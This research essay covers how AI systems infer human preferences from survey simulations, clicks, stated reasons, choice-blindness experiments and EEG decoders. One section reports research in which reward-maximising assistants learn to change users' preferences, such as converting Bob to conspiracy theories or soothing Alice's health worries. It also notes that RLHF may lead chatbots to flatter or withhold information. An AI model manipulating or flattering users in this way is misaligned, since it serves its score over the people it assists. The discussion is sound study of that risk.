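*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to predict individuals this way. The researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the researchers also had participants answer the questions again two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the simulations matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately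 as the participants reproduced their own answers.

The 85% score measures the simulation's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If someone repeats 80 of her 100 answers after two weeks, a simulation that scores 85% matches 68 of the 100, not 85. The comparison is fair because we can't expect a system to predict her answers much better than she repeats them. But the score doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from knowing about the individual.

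Suppose a system has to predict whether each smoker wants to quit. If it says yes for everyone, it will be right about 68% of the time, based on the survey by VanFrank and colleagues. If smokers give the same answer two weeks later 80% of the time (an invented figure), the system's score is 68 divided by 80, or 85%, even though it has learned nothing about any particular smoker. The interview study had better evidence than this, and its title states the researchers' conclusion that detailed self-reports make simulations more accurate. The example only shows why a high score needs to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

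Later studies have focused on this comparison. They call a simulation built from one person's real answers a *digital twin*. A widely used dataset, Twin-2K-500, which Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, contains more than 2,000 people's answers to 500 questions, plus 88 further questions whose answers the twin has to predict. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses this dataset and argues that covering more of a person's life isn't enough to produce a faithful twin, because the system also has to work out which of the person's earlier answers bear on the new question, and in which direction. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that richer descriptions of people don't make language models accurate about individuals.

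*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that a low average error on personality questionnaires isn't evidence that a model is predicting the individual. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so a model that predicts a middling score for everybody will have a low average error even though it is wrong about unusual people. In many of the tests, the models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to each model's own default. GPT-4 showed the most convincing signs of responding to the individual, though only for some traits.

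Training on more human data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes training two fairly small models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. On studies outside their training data, the models reproduced the spread of people's answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o did. That would be useful to a pollster, but a personal assistant needs to predict where its own user falls in that spread, and a model can get the spread right without being able to do this.

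When a model lacks information about someone, it tends to assume what is typical. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites research across European countries in which simulated respondents reflected assumptions about their country rather than individual attitudes. Filling gaps this way is often sensible. GUIDE did well early on because it started from what similar investors wanted, and any use of Bayes' rule needs a prior. But it makes the model more likely to be wrong about people who aren't typical.

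Suppose a model has learned from its training text that 90% of commuters want the fastest route, and that what people say about their preferences is right 90% of the time. When a commuter says she wants speed, the model raises the probability that she does from 90% to about 99%. When the driver who loves scenery says so, the model raises the probability from 10% to only 50%. She has to tell it again, in a way that counts as independent evidence, before it reaches the 90% confidence it had about the typical commuter before asking anything. The model will continue to assume she has typical preferences on subjects that never come up.

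A system that shows its guesses lets her object, as the film viewers could. But she has to notice the guess first, and a plausible description of a typical person is easy to agree with. A better test would be to replace her interview with another person's and see whether the system's predictions for her get worse. If they don't, the system wasn't using what she said.

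## When words, choices and later judgements disagree, which shows the preference?

A smoker lights a cigarette in the evening, tells her doctor that she wants to quit, and regrets the cigarette the next morning. A system can't always use one of these to correct the other two, because people's choices and their accounts of those choices can both be misleading. What people seem to want also sometimes depends on how someone asks.

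### Feeds that follow clicks

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale. Their ranking systems predict what each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and the companies treat this engagement as a sign that the user wants to see more of the same. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption by asking 806 Twitter users, recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

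Users rated the ranking system's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a tiny difference compared with how much ratings varied. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. For political tweets, then, the time people spent conflicted with what they said they wanted.

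The researchers simulated a Twitter feed ranked by what users said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the roughly twenty she had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, since each rated only about twenty. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people's considered answers are free of the biases in their clicks. Milli and colleagues contrast it with an experiment on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

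Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that many algorithms predict the wrong thing. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences, and people can click mindlessly. They call a task an *inversion problem* when its goal depends on a mental state and the system has to work backwards to that state from behaviour. Their example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and keeps the kitchen stocked. They assume that the manufacturer makes money only by selling pantries, so it has no reason to push food on anyone. But if the owner finishes a packet of biscuits the night it arrives, a pantry that predicts her eating perfectly will order more, even if she wishes there were none in the house. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, similarly argue that an algorithm that learns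 from biased decisions will fail to reflect what people prefer, even if its predictions are accurate.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which more engagement can make users worse off. In a simple example with invented numbers, the first ten posts in a session are each worth one unit to a user, and each further post takes away 0.2 units through lost sleep. If she reads 40 posts, she gains 10 − 6 = 4 units. If changes to the feed get her to read 55, her gain falls to 1, although the company's engagement figures clearly improve. At 65 posts she loses one unit per session, and she deletes the app. In the paper's model, engagement likewise climbs steadily until users go "cold turkey".

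Designers who are told to infer mental states still need a way to do it. The empty biscuit packet also fits someone who loves biscuits and has no regrets, so the pantry has to choose between planners, like any other system that learns from behaviour. Milli and colleagues mention a partial solution, which is to look at when users come back to a site instead of how long they stay, on the theory that returning is more deliberate than scrolling. That would help with the user who deletes the app, but not with the smoker, who returns to the shop every few days.

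### Reasons that people invent

People sometimes say what will make a good impression instead of what they think, a tendency psychologists call *social desirability bias*. A system can allow for it if its designers know how common it is. In the earlier example of the smoker who tells her doctor she wants to quit, the figure of 80% was based on 20% of contented smokers saying the same. If 60% of them would say it, the figure falls to 57%.

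People can also give wrong explanations without lying. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often don't know why they did something but will readily give a reason. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

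Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions with a plausible theory about causes, not by observing their own thinking. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effects. If those who had read it were observing their own thinking, their answers should have been more accurate than the other students' guesses.

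This makes the question "Why do you go this way?" less useful than it looked. A driver who says "I like the view" gives the answer any stranger would guess. A more personal answer isn't necessarily better. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide." Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it without the pairs.

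Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Critics also reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and concluded that its participants did have some access to their own reasoning. These experiments tested whether people know why they responded as they did, not whether they know what they want. The smoker may be wrong about why she started smoking and still be right that she wants to stop.

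Johansson, Hall and colleagues found in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) that people can even be mistaken about what they chose. According to a summary by the medical publisher NEJM, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to decide. In six of the trials, the experimenter showed them the chosen photograph again and asked why they had picked it, but in three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to show them the rejected photograph instead.

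In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and had still not noticed 70% by the end. Some explained their choice by features found only in the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. A system reading the transcripts would therefore have trouble telling which explanations were invented.

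Researchers call this effect *choice blindness*. Besides strangers' faces, they have found it with consumer products, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, as *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without saying so. If an assistant asks its user to confirm a summary of her preferences and she doesn't object, the summary may still be wrong, because she may have missed a mistake or noticed it and said nothing.

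### Preferences that depend on the question

People also contradict themselves when the options differ and there is money at stake. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets with about the same average value. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a small prize, say a 90% chance of $10, and the other had a low chance of a large prize, say a 10% chance of $90. Many people chose the safer bet but then asked for more money to part with the riskier one, a pattern known as *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that when people set a price, they start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds.

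Preference reversals are a serious problem for a system that assumes a fixed reward function. Suppose it observes a person choose the safer bet ten times and put a higher price on the riskier one ten times. If it gives these responses equal weight, they cancel out, as the scenic and motorway trips did, and the system infers that she is indifferent. In fact, she consistently favours the safer bet when choosing and the riskier one when pricing. The designers could give less weight to either her choices or her prices, but that would be another assumption about which of her responses are mistakes.

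Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of looking up one they already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a person might do this. She evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as beauty or health, then weighs the results against each other in a way that can depend on the situation. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. Their example is someone who has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. She may not prefer either option or regard them as equally good. If they were equal, an extra $100 in one country should decide it, but it probably wouldn't.

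Choosing can also change what someone likes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it and liked the rejected option less. So an early question in an interview may affect the answers to later ones.

This changes what the earlier figures in bits mean. When someone constructs an answer on the spot, her reply removes the system's uncertainty about how she will answer that question, but it doesn't show that she already held the preference. A different question might have produced the opposite ranking and removed just as many bits.

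People don't make up all their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets that were close in value, and hardly anyone would reverse a preference for $500 over $5. Someone with a peanut allergy will avoid peanuts whether a researcher watches her shop, asks her or offers her a discount. Even arbitrary prices can have a sensible order. The link between people's social security numbers and what they will pay is an example of what the economist Dan Ariely and colleagues call *coherent arbitrariness*, a topic Schilbach (2020) teaches in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*. A high number raises what someone offers for both an ordinary wine and a better one, but she still generally offers more for the better one. A system could therefore rely on her ranking and ignore the amounts. It can also ask in more than one way, because a ranking that several methods produce is more likely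 to be one she already had.

### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

Even if every method identifies the same preference today, that preference may be different next year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow, especially if it helped to change her mind. Suppose its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

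In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues allow it to change, including through the system's own actions. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because by then he wants them. If the system adds up Bob's reward at each moment, three steps give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further step adds 100. The best policy is therefore to convert him and keep him converted. The system doesn't have to be programmed to manipulate Bob, because changing what he wants is one way to get a higher total. Recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

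If the system planned only one step ahead, it would have no reason to convert Bob, since all the benefits come later. But it would then have a reason to show him clickbait, which gets his attention now and costs his trust afterwards. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. They also compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a problem with each:

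| What the system tries to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | Making her easier to please raises the score |
| Her final preferences | What she wanted before the system influenced her doesn't count |
| Her initial preferences | She may get stuck with views she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
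| Her preferences at each moment, as long as the system doesn't change how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate preferences, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

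These are toy examples, and we can't tell from their numbers alone whether an influence is bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but many parents would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point, and note that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to change people for the better.

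An assistant can change people's preferences by asking about them. Suppose a film viewer is equally likely to prefer comedies or dramas. A neutral question with a truthful answer removes one bit of uncertainty. If the assistant instead asks, "You like dramas best, don't you?", and everyone who prefers dramas says yes, but so do 40% of those who prefer comedies, a yes raises the probability of dramas to only 71%. On average, the question removes about 0.4 bits. The problem is worse if the comedy fans who said yes then start watching dramas and come to like them. The assistant's guess would then look correct in its records, even though these viewers preferred comedies when it asked.

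Experiments suggest this can happen. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites reports that giving people false information about their own choices changed their later preferences and shifted their political attitudes and voting intentions. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) got people to make the opposite mistake and reject an outcome they had wanted, by having them reach it through an incorrect movement. This also changed their later preferences. An assistant that misremembers a user's choice and repeats the mistake to her is doing something similar to the experimenter with the swapped photograph. Even honest questions have some influence, as the 2025 experiments on rewording comparisons found. None of this evidence covers months of conversation with one assistant, where the effects might build up or the user might learn to push back.

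Training can reward such influence. In RLHF, raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by winning them over. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain why chatbots sometimes flatter people or hide information from them.

### What should count?

Better measurement would not settle which preferences a system should serve when a person's choices, words and later judgements conflict. One answer is to go by her choices, which has the advantage that nobody else decides what is good for her. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that policies meant to steer people away from mistakes have to assume that certain behaviour is good for everyone, although people want different things. A pantry that treated every late-night biscuit as a mistake would annoy many people who simply like biscuits. But Ludwig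 and colleagues also note that people make mistakes about very consequential decisions, and respecting their choices does little about these. Going by choices also gives no reason to object to what happened to Bob, since he now chooses conspiracy theories.

Another proposal is to use the person's *informed preference*, which is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. This works well for the driver who has her two routes mixed up, because the app can correct her belief without changing her tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but argue that they fail when someone's preferences change for reasons other than information. Someone may practise an art form until she appreciates it, or lower her hopes to fit an oppressive life, without being better informed at either point. The smoker probably already knows that cigarettes are bad for her,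 so information may not help her either.

The smoker's judgement on reflection is more useful here. She wishes she didn't have the craving, so a system that helps her quit is following her own judgement, not a doctor's. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which roughly means that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Ludwig and colleagues more modestly suggest that algorithms act as thought partners and help people get closer to *reflective equilibrium*, a state where someone's judgements and principles fit together.

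Reflection may not lead to one answer. If people construct preferences when someone asks, they may also construct them while reflecting, and the result could depend on who starts the conversation and which arguments come first. People may also hate getting what they firmly wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. It is hard to say whether the assistant should follow his present ambition or his later dislike. Considered judgements can also be unattractive. For example, Twitter users asked for a feed with fewer posts from their opponents but as much hostility towards those opponents as before.

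Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, lets the user's values develop without manipulation, and refuses to harm other people. They argue that engineers already do something like this, because raters in RLHF usually judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than by what they would personally enjoy. Such standards can also guide a system when a person's preferences don't settle what it should do. If the smoker asks for help quitting on Sunday and for a carton of cigarettes on Monday, a good assistant could remind her what she said and then let her decide.

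But people also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Some would want it to refuse the order on Monday, because that is what they would ask for on Sunday. Others would find even a reminder patronising. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that they can't give a definitive set of standards and that society will have to decide collectively. Until it does, much of the decision rests with the companies that train the systems. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, an assistant would still have to infer what each user wants in order to help her. Before it can decide whether to remind the smoker, refuse her or simply place the order, it needs some idea of whether she meant what she said on Sunday.

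## What can be read about preferences from brain activity?

A smoker's decision to have an evening cigarette and her answer to the doctor both start in her brain. Some researchers therefore propose recording her brain activity as well, hoping it contains information about what she wants that is missing from her choices and words.

### The case for brain data

Supporters of using brain recordings expect them to provide more and better data. Someone who types answers to questions for half an hour produces a few pages of text. If she wears a recording device while typing, she also produces a continuous record of her reactions, although much of it may be noise. The data might be better because they could show something about how she reached her answers. A system trained only on the answers may learn a different way of producing them, which could go wrong in new situations. In preference learning,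 supporters hope that recordings would rule out some of the reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, uses *B(t)* for a person's brain activity over time, *A(t)* for everything she observably does, and *B\*(t)* for the brain activity that a scanner or electrodes record. Because voluntary actions originate in the brain, *B(t)* in principle includes *A(t)*. *B\*(t)* captures only part of *B(t)*, but that part may include things that never show up in *A(t)*. For example, a rater may pick the better of two chatbot answers but find one of its sentences patronising, which her click doesn't record. Donoso argues that ratings reflect only part of how people value things, and proposes adding *reinforcement learning from human brain* to ordinary training. Since brain recordings are scarce and expensive, engineers would save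 them for the steps where they help most.

The paper is theoretical, and its author works for a company called Ouroboros Neurotechnologies. The notation shows only that recordings could contain extra information about preferences. Much of the information that a recording adds to behavioural data may be about something other than preferences, such as how tired the rater is.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review a wider range of proposals. One is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, partly so that they represent the world more as people do. Another, *brain-informed process supervision*, would train a system on how a person reaches an answer as well as on the answer. A third is to try to infer the brain's reward functions. The suggested methods include inverse reinforcement learning, so this proposal would still face the problem of working backwards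 from behaviour. Mineault and colleagues describe many of these ideas as embryonic and warn that naively copying the brain would also copy its flaws.

Sixteen researchers and specialists at a workshop in January 2023 discussed using brain signals as a reward for AI systems, among other ideas. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they expected the technologies with the largest potential benefit to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Today's implanted electrodes, for example, damage too many cells for researchers to use them across the whole brain.

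Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, introduced the term *passive brain-computer interface* (BCI) for a device that reads a person's mental state without the person trying to send a command. Zander Labs' *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning* lists four advantages of such devices over the ratings used in RLHF. The rater doesn't have to do anything. Her reactions arrive continuously, so a system can match them to particular words instead of a whole answer. They may include judgements she overrules before giving a rating. A device could also track several states at once, such as surprise and mental effort.

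The Foresight Institute's podcast summary *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* reports Zander's belief that passive brain-computer interfaces may be the most concrete way to make AI systems act in line with human values. Zander has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded Zander Labs, which develops the technology and has received €30 million from Germany's Cyberagentur, which funds cybersecurity research.

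His claims about what the devices can detect are more modest. In BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *A cartoon vision became research*, a profile by his university, he says, "We cannot tell whether someone wants to bake a pizza tonight." He says the devices can detect whether someone understands something, is surprised or is reacting emotionally. But wanting a pizza is the sort of preference an assistant needs to know about. The assistant could suggest a pizza and look for a reaction, but it would have to work out from the user's surprise or pleasure whether she wants one.

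### How researchers build a decoder

A *decoder* is a model trained to predict a mental state from recorded brain activity. Researchers usually build one in five steps:

1. **Stimulus.** They show a person many examples of something, such as true and false sentences, and log exactly when each one appears.
2. **Recording.** They record her brain activity and cut out a short stretch after each stimulus, called a *trial*. They remove blinks, muscle activity and electrical noise as far as they can.
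3. **Label.** They label each trial according to what they showed her or what she reported, for example "false sentence" or "disagreed".
4. **Classifier.** An algorithm looks for patterns in the recordings that differ between the labels.
5. **Test.** They use the algorithm to predict the labels of trials it hasn't seen, and count how often it is right.

One common classifier, *linear discriminant analysis*, calculates a score for each trial by adding up weighted measurements:

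$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Each *x<sub>i</sub>* is a measurement, such as the average voltage at one electrode between 300 and 350 milliseconds after a word appeared. The algorithm chooses the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the constant *b* to separate the two labels' scores as far as possible relative to the variation within each label. It then labels a new trial according to whether *s* is above or below zero.

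Testing a decoder on unseen trials is essential because algorithms easily find patterns in noise. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) used 768 measurements per trial, from 64 electrodes in 12 time windows, but one of their tasks had only about 120 training trials per person. With so many measurements and so few trials, some set of weights would probably separate the two labels perfectly even if the researchers had assigned them by tossing a coin. Such a decoder would be right only about half the time on new trials.

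A decoder can also score well by luck. The same task left about 30 test trials per person, and a decoder that guessed at random would get at least 20 of them right about 5% of the time. So a score of 63% for one person is weak evidence that a decoder works, although the same average across a dozen people would be much stronger evidence.

### Brain scans that predict choices

Decoders could help economists when there are no choices to learn from, such as when a product isn't on sale yet. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) tested whether brain responses could be used instead. They recorded people's brain responses to options when the people weren't choosing between them, then built models relating these responses to choices. They used the models to predict choices about new items and by new groups of people, and considered the predictions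 accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

This is good evidence that brain activity contains information about preferences even when people aren't making decisions. But the models had to learn from choices what a favourable response looks like, so Smith and colleagues had to observe some choices before they could predict others.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, people in a scanner decided which crowdfunding projects to fund. The nucleus accumbens, a small, deep brain region that responds to rewards, was more active for projects they chose than for those they turned down. This difference appeared early in each presentation, before they could indicate a choice. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, differed later, and each region independently helped predict individual decisions. Because participants knew they had to choose, the scanner may have picked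 up the beginning of a decision rather than an existing preference.

*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports a more careful test of whether brain activity follows preferences or just the amount of something on offer. Participants chose between bundles of two milkshakes in varying amounts, and the researchers used these choices to work out which bundles each person liked equally. Activity in several reward-related regions was higher for bundles that people preferred and didn't vary between bundles they liked equally. Participants' bids for the bundles agreed with their choices but were associated with activity in different regions, so a decoder built for choices might read the wrong regions when someone is naming a price.

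These methods need a scanner, which rules out everyday use. EEG equipment is cheaper and easier to carry, but it mostly picks up activity near the surface of the brain, and some of the regions in these studies lie deeper. Implanted electrodes can reach those regions, but they require surgery. Donoso also cites decoders that turn imagined, attempted or inner speech into text. These could let someone communicate without speaking, but a system would still have to interpret the person's words like any other stated preference.

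### Agreement and disagreement

EEG researchers interested in chatbots have looked for people's reactions to text rather than their rankings of options. Gherman and Zander, whose paper lists Zander's company among its affiliations, tried to detect three such reactions. They invited 18 students and analysed data from 13. Questionnaires had shown that the students held broadly egalitarian views about race, gender and sexuality, so the researchers could guess which statements the students would agree with.

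The participants watched 16 news clips of about a minute each, on subjects such as immigration and women's rights. After each clip, they read ten comments one word at a time, and only the last word showed which side the comment was on. One comment was "Women in Iran deserve more independence," and another said that Iranian women who don't cover their heads should be imprisoned. Participants pressed a button after each comment to report whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. In a separate task, they judged factual statements such as "A baby cat is called a puppy."

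The researchers set aside a fifth of the trials for a final test. They also used cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the remaining trials and testing on the rest. Guessing would score about 50% in each row:

| What the decoder had to tell apart | Cross-validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words and neutral words | 78% | 76% |
| False statements and true statements | 66% | 62% |
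| Agreement and disagreement | 49% | 52% |

The high score for moral words is hard to interpret. The moral words always came at the end of a sentence, after a short pause with a cross on the screen, while neutral words such as "should" and "about" came in the middle. A decoder could therefore score well by recognising the end of a sentence. The moral words also carried more meaning and emotion. Gherman and Zander acknowledge these differences and regard the comparison between agreement and disagreement as a more direct test of moral judgement.

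In that comparison, the decoder did no better than guessing. In cross-validation, it beat chance for only one of the 13 participants. The researchers could easily get the same information without brain data. Participants reported it by pressing a button, and the researchers' guesses, based on the questionnaires and the wording of the comments, matched the button for about 89% of comments. They dropped the other 11% before training the decoder, so it failed even on the clearer cases. This failure is the most important of the three results for learning preferences, because an assistant that can detect only that its user reacts strongly to immigration can be careful with the subject but can't determine which policy she would support.

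The decoder for false statements worked better. It beat chance in cross-validation for 12 of the 13 participants, and its accuracy in the final test averaged 62% across all 13, which is very unlikely to be luck. Removing signals that probably came from the eyes and muscles lowered the accuracy only to 59%. With higher accuracy, a decoder like this could mark the passages of a chatbot's answer that a reader thinks are wrong. But a reader may think a sentence is false and still want to read it, for example in a joke or a piece of fiction they asked for.

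### Satisfied and dissatisfied readers

Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, came closer to measuring preferences. They started with 53 questions, each with one AI-generated answer intended to satisfy readers and one intended not to. Ninety-six people rated the answers online, and the researchers kept the 25 most satisfying and the 25 least satisfying. Thirty other people then read all 50 in a laboratory while wearing EEG caps. Each answer stayed on the screen for 12 seconds, and the participant then rated it from 1 (very dissatisfactory) to 5 (very satisfactory). The researchers labelled each trial with that participant's own rating, to allow for disagreement about the same answer.

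The recordings differed on average in two ways. While people read answers they later rated 5, slow *delta* waves grew stronger towards the front and sides of the head, a difference that was clear from about four seconds in. While they read answers they later rated 1, the much faster *gamma* activity weakened on the right side during the first four seconds. Each difference was about half a standard deviation. A neural network trained to separate the 1s from the 5s was right 81% of the time.

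Some of this signal may not come from the brain. Muscles in the face and jaw produce electrical activity at the same frequencies as gamma waves, and people may frown at a bad answer. Park and colleagues argue that muscles would have affected both sides of the head. That argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. If the network was partly detecting frowns, a camera might be able to replace the electrodes.

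They describe the 81% as a demonstration of feasibility and not as an estimate of accuracy in real use. One reason for caution is that the network only had to distinguish the most extreme ratings, which made up 796 of the 1,500 trials. Suppose that the signal rises evenly with satisfaction and is equally noisy at every level. The accuracy for telling apart two equally common ratings that are *k* points apart is then

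$$\Phi(0.22\,k)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, and the figure 0.22 makes the result 81% when *k* is 4. For ratings two points apart, the accuracy falls to 67%, and for ratings one point apart it is only 59%. This is a rough calculation, but it is relevant to RLHF because raters often compare two reasonably good answers.

The researchers also pooled the trials from all 30 participants before splitting them into training and test sets, so the network was tested on new trials from people it had already trained on. Recordings vary between people for reasons such as the shape of the skull, and a network can learn to recognise whose recording it has. Suppose Anna finds 20 answers very satisfying and 5 very dissatisfying, while Ben has the opposite reaction. A network that recognised them and always guessed each person's usual rating would be right 80% of the time without detecting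 satisfaction. The real ratings were probably less lopsided, because everyone read equal numbers of good and bad answers. Still, Park and colleagues accept that individual differences may have raised the score, and they recommend testing future decoders on people who weren't in the training data. A device that each user calibrates could legitimately train on her own recordings, but recognising her wouldn't help it distinguish her good reactions from her bad ones.

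Everyone also read the same 50 answers, so the network had usually trained on other people's recordings of an answer before the researchers tested it on that answer. It might have partly learned to recognise particular answers, perhaps from how long they took to read, which would help because most people rated a given answer similarly. Ruling this out would require a test with new answers. The accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across the five rounds of testing. With about 159 trials in each round, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.

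Even if the network worked just as well on new people and new answers, it would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. The two ratings were about equally common in the test, but a good chatbot should disappoint people much less often than it pleases them. Suppose a user finds 10 out of 100 answers very dissatisfying and the other 90 very satisfying. At the study's error rates, the network would flag about 8 of the 10 bad answers and about 18 of the good ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right.

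Park and colleagues used people's ratings to train their network to recognise satisfaction in brain signals. The training data can therefore contain some of the biases they hope brain signals will avoid, such as the tendency to give the answer that seems expected. If a participant gave an answer a 5 out of politeness, her recording went into the training data as an example of satisfaction.

### Decoding during a conversation

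Both groups worked *offline*, analysing the data after they had recorded it. They knew when each word or answer had appeared, and they could clean up a whole recording before analysing it. During a conversation, a system has to interpret the signal as it arrives. If the person is reading, it also has to know which words she is looking at. Gherman and Zander suggest tracking her eyes, but they excluded five people from their own analysis, four of them because their eye-tracking data was too noisy.

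In a small pilot study, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, including Zander, (2026) applied decoders to spoken conversation. Two men first watched a cursor jump around a grid and judged whether each jump was acceptable as a way of reaching a target. The decoders distinguished jumps towards the target from jumps away from it with 67% accuracy for one man and 64% for the other. Each man then talked with an AI system that presented sentences whose endings varied in how expected they were. One was "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold."

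The researchers ran each decoder over the recorded conversation 50 times a second, to imitate live use. If the decoders had carried over from the grid task, their output should have changed after the surprising words. Instead, it fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to those words. The output also fluctuated when the researchers ran the decoders continuously over a recording from the grid task, including between jumps. The decoders had learned to distinguish two kinds of jump just after a jump, but not to detect when nothing relevant was happening.

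The difference between the tasks may also have contributed. A cursor moves either towards its target or away from it, but how expected a word is depends on its context in many ways, as Mihić Zidar and colleagues point out. Surprise is also a poor guide to disagreement in conversation, because people are often pleased to hear something they didn't expect.

A decoder for mental effort gave more encouraging results with two other men. The researchers trained it while the men did subtraction, then applied it to a spelling game with an AI host. As the words got harder, its estimates clearly rose for one man, but the results for the other were inconclusive. Such a decoder could help a tutoring program detect that a student is struggling, but it wouldn't show whether she wants an easier exercise or is enjoying the challenge.

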